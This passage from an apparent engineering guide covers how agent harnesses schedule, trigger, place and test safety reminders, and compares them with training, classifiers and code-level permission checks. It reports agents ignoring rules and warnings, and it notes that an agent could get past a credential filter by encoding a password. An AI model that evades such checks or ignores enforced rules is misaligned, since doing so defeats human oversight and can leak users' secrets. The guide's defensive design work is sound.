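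*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides a good example of paired analysis. Agents running GLM 5.2 spent 24 hours on each of 29 machine learning competitions. In one version, the harness sent a short message about elapsed time after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the session. The share of runs good enough for a medal was 59.4% without the messages and 48.9% with them. The paired estimate of the loss was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 17.9). Agents without the messages did better in eight competitions, worse in one and the same in the other 20. If the messages made no difference, a split at least this lopsided among the nine competitions that weren't ties would occur about 4% of the time.

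Four short messages use almost no tokens, so their length can't explain the loss. The researchers suggest distraction, but a message about elapsed time could also make an agent finish too soon, and a safety reminder wouldn't necessarily do that. In sessions of at most six hours, the medal rate was 37.9% without the messages and 37.1% with them. But those agents also had to produce a single solution instead of as many as they liked, so session length may not explain the different result. The confidence intervals treat the 29 competitions as fixed, so predictions for other tasks would be less certain.

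### Choosing an interval

A simple model shows which quantities determine how often to repeat a reminder. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the chance of a violation at each step is αt, where t is the number of steps since the last reminder. Let c be the full cost of one reminder, including any harm to the task, and v the cost of one violation. With a reminder every n steps, the average risk is about αn/2, so the cost per step is

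c/n + αvn/2.

The first term falls as reminders become rarer, while the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2c/(αv)).

With c = 1, v = 1,000 and α = 0.00001, the best interval is 14 steps. Over a 200-step session, the total loss from reminders and violations is then about 28, compared with about 200 if the rule appears only at the start. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since reminding twice or half as often raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, multiplying v by 100 shortens the interval only tenfold, to between one and two steps.

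If the risk of a violation doesn't grow with distance from the last reminder, α is zero and repeating the reminder periodically has no benefit, however serious the violation. A constant risk that remains even right after a reminder doesn't change the best interval, because no schedule reduces it. The first thing to measure is therefore whether violations become more common with distance from the last reminder.

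Evidence on the shape of that growth is limited. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), each additional function an agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of following a coding instruction. If compliance started at 95%, it would fall to 91% after ten functions and 86% after twenty at that rate. But the decline was uneven, and the researchers looked for it only after noticing a pattern in the data. In some runs, the agent broke the instruction early and followed it 55% of the time afterwards. Early failures suggest that the agent never reliably followed the instruction, and a better reminder schedule later in the session wouldn't prevent them.

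Risk may also level off, as drift did in the chats that Dongre and colleagues studied. Suppose it starts to grow at the same rate as before but approaches a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every ten steps. Each reminder can then prevent at most 0.001 violations. Preventing them is worth 1, which is no more than the performance lost to the reminder. No interval is worthwhile, whereas the best interval under the linear model was 14 steps. The two risk curves look similar for the first few steps, so the developer has to measure violations both soon after the last reminder and long after it.

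### Fixed intervals and event triggers

The interval model treats all steps alike, but most safety rules apply to only a few. If a 200-step session contains three risky steps, a reminder every 14 steps appears 14 times, and the latest one is on average six or seven steps old when a risky step comes. A perfect event trigger would insert three reminders, each immediately before the step that needs it. A real trigger also fires on harmless steps and misses some risky ones. When it misses a risky step, the agent has only the system prompt to rely on, unless the harness also repeats the rule on a slow timer.

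A developer who combines a timer and a trigger in one reminder has to check whether it fires when either condition holds or only when both do. Pydantic's toolkit requires both, so a reminder with a timer interval of five requests would miss about four in five risky moments. The developer can avoid this by using two separate reminders, one with the trigger and an interval of one request, and the other with only the timer.

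Event triggers are also difficult to use because the harness usually inserts a reminder before the model has chosen its next action, so the trigger must rely on a guess about that action. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model propose an action first. If the trigger fires, the harness discards the proposal, inserts the reminder and has the model choose again. This requires an extra model call only when the trigger fires.

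For reminders based on tool results, the same researchers use filters to limit false alarms. Fixed rules first check for clear signals, such as a compiler error. A second model then assesses less obvious cases and must be at least 90% confident. The harness inserts only reminders that pass these filters, removes duplicates and caps the total number.

An event trigger can still cause too many reminders if its condition is common. Brilliantov and colleagues added a message that appeared when the agent's processors were less than half busy, with at least five minutes between messages, so a 12-hour session could contain up to 144. On average, the agents ranked above 58.8% of human competitors without the message and 51.1% with it, a significant loss. The message was about efficiency. Low processor use often didn't indicate a problem, since an agent may be reading or planning. In *Building Effective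 AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reminders that fired on every step caused the agent to loop on the reminder itself until the developers limited them.

An event trigger is a better starting point than a fixed schedule for a safety reminder with fixed wording, because the reminder can't adapt to the situation. A slow timer can be added if tests show that the trigger misses too much. Event triggers may not always beat fixed schedules, since the memory agent built by Wu and colleagues did about as well when it reminded at every step, but that agent adapted its messages to the situation.

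### Comparing placements

Placement needs a separate test with the text and schedule held constant. Developers have reached opposite conclusions about where to put reminders. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes early trials in which the agent followed reminders in the user role noticeably more often than those in the system role, though it gives no figures. Pydantic moved from user content to system prompts. Both choices could be right, because the models that Laddha and colleagues tested differed widely in which source they followed when instructions conflicted.

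A developer could first test placement with a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a particular word in the next commit message. The harness could insert the request once in each possible position and count how often the agent complies. The developer needs only about 36 sessions per position to distinguish 50% compliance from 80%. The results would rule out positions where the model ignores the request, but they wouldn't guarantee that the agent follows a safety rule in the remaining positions.

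Testing a reminder is worthwhile because models may ignore it even when the harness places it well. Luo and colleagues inserted reminders right after a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, made a relevant error. The model corrected or avoided the error in 45.8% of cases. After training on 2,000 examples of following reminders, along with ordinary coding examples, it did so in 77.1%.

Until a test shows otherwise, the full rule should go in the system prompt, and a short reminder should go after the latest tool results, outside the cached text. The reminder should use whichever message role the model follows best.

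### Training the behaviour into the model

A model that has learned a behaviour in training may not need reminders for it. Luo and colleagues published their method, On-Policy Reminder Distillation, in October 2026. Its reminders concern coding mistakes, such as ignoring a tool's error message or changing too many files.

The model being trained, called the student, attempts coding tasks without reminders, and a program tests each solution. If the solution passes, training makes the student more likely to repeat what it did. If it fails, the researchers' software writes reminders from the record of the run. One reminder is based on the failed tests and stays visible throughout. Each of the others concerns a single decision and is visible only at that decision.

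A second copy of the model, the teacher, then processes the student's failed run with the reminders added, without attempting the task again. At each token, the teacher calculates which continuations are likely given the reminders, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to act as if it had received the reminders, in situations created by its own mistakes. The researchers replace the teacher with the current student four times during training.

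The table gives the average share of tasks solved on three sets of software problems. No model received reminders during these tests.

| Stage | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| After training on coding and following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| After reminder distillation | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The whole procedure added 11.3 and 11.5 points. Ordinary training on examples produced about half of each gain, and distillation added 6.3 and 5.4 points. Some of the gain from distillation may come from practice on successful runs, because the researchers varied the weight of the failed runs but never set it to zero. In a separate check on 200 tasks, the trained smaller model made 222 errors of the kinds the reminders address, compared with 446 for the original.

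Training worked at least as well as inserting reminders during the task. After the preparatory training, reminders at run time raised the smaller model's average by 4.9 points, to about 46.5%. After distillation, the model averaged 47.9% without reminders. The run-time reminders also had an advantage, because one of them summarised the failed tests from an earlier attempt, which an agent normally wouldn't have.

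The results concern task success, so they don't show that the method works for safety rules. Training on a safety rule requires examples where the rule seems to apply but doesn't, or the student may learn to refuse too much. Training suits broad, stable rules, such as not sending credentials to strangers. It is a poor fit for a rule that one customer sets and may soon change. Developers who can't train the model have to use other methods.

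### Classifiers and permission checks

A separate classifier can inspect the agent's actions without adding anything to its context. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 109 actions, fewer than 10 of them harmful. Blocking them all would stop a lot of legitimate work. The harness could instead pass flagged actions to a stronger model or ask the user, and block automatically only in the clearest cases. It could also respond with a reminder, but that may not work if the violation is deliberate.

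When a program can recognise the forbidden action, a permission check in code is more reliable than a reminder. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses such a check to stop repetitive behaviour. The harness compares each tool call with the previous 20. If a call appears three times with the same arguments, the harness skips it and inserts a warning. If the agent repeats the call after the warning, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to continue. The developers added the pause, which the model can't bypass, because a model can ignore a warning.

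A harness can also withhold a capability. In that system, the subagent that explores code has no tool for changing files, so it needs no reminder to leave them alone. For the password rule, the harness could search every outgoing file for the passwords in auth.ts and block any file that contains one. An agent could still evade this check by encoding the password, and a simple search can't determine whether a program is malware. A check also has to permit exceptions, such as the placeholder password, or it will cause the same problems as an overcautious model.

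Reminders are still useful alongside such checks. An agent that knows the rule can choose a permitted method at once instead of repeatedly attempting blocked ones. Reminders are also the easiest option for rules that depend on meaning and context, which a program can't evaluate.

### When harm is rare but severe

A developer might keep a reminder even if ordinary tests show no benefit. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a dangerous decision, and a reminder lowers the chance of a violation in those sessions from 12.4% to 1.0%. The reminder would then prevent one violation in about 88,000 sessions. To detect this effect in ordinary sessions, the developer would need about 800,000 runs per version.

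Whether such a reminder is worthwhile depends on its cost. On Claude Opus 5.5, persistent reminders on each of 80 requests cost about 23 cents per session, including an assumed 60 tokens of reasoning about each reminder. They are worthwhile only if a violation costs more than about $20,000. If they also caused one session in 100 to fail, at $3.07 per failure, that threshold would rise by $2,700. A trigger that inserts one temporary reminder per session costs about 0.22 cents, which lowers the threshold to about $200. The severity of a violation is therefore a better reason to use a precise trigger than to repeat the reminder constantly.

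A developer could justify almost any reminder by assuming an enormous harm. Testing the reminder in sessions with a planted dangerous decision guards against this. The rare event becomes common in these sessions, so a few hundred runs can show whether the reminder changes what the agent does. If it makes no difference there, the severity of the harm is no reason to keep it. If it helps, the developer can estimate from logs how often such decisions arise and multiply that rate by the measured effect.

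The planted tests must include enough runs to detect a small benefit. Anthropic removed its malware reminder because it no longer gave a measurable benefit in a test with 610 malicious runs per model. When a model refuses about 95% of requests, an unpaired comparison of two sets of 610 runs can reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points or more, provided the runs are independent. A smaller benefit could still matter if the harm were severe enough, but then the developer also needs a permission check or human approval.

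### A decision procedure

1. Define the harm and the action that causes it. If a program can recognise the action, block it or require approval in code.
2. State the full rule once in the system prompt, including those of subagents, and make sure that compaction can't remove it. The wording should cover what the agent should do when the rule doesn't apply.
3. Test the agent on planted decisions early and late in long sessions. If it breaks the rule as often at the start as later, improve the wording or the enforcement. If violations are rare throughout, don't repeat the rule.
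4. If violations increase with distance, add a short temporary reminder just before the risky action. Add a timer only if the trigger misses too many cases. The interval formula gives a starting value, and the developer should also test half and double that value. The timer should count tokens, not turns.
5. Compare sessions with and without the reminder on the same tasks, including harmless ones that resemble violations. Before the test, set the smallest gain in safety that would justify the reminder and the largest acceptable losses in task success and money.
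6. Release the reminder to a small share of sessions first. Log when it fires, how often the agent refuses or comments on it, and how many sessions end with work unfinished.
7. Repeat the tests for every new model, including the smaller ones that run subagents, and after any major change to the harness. Start each time from a version without the reminder, so that it has to prove its value again. If it no longer helps on planted decisions, remove it but keep the tests, and restore it if a later model starts to break the rule.
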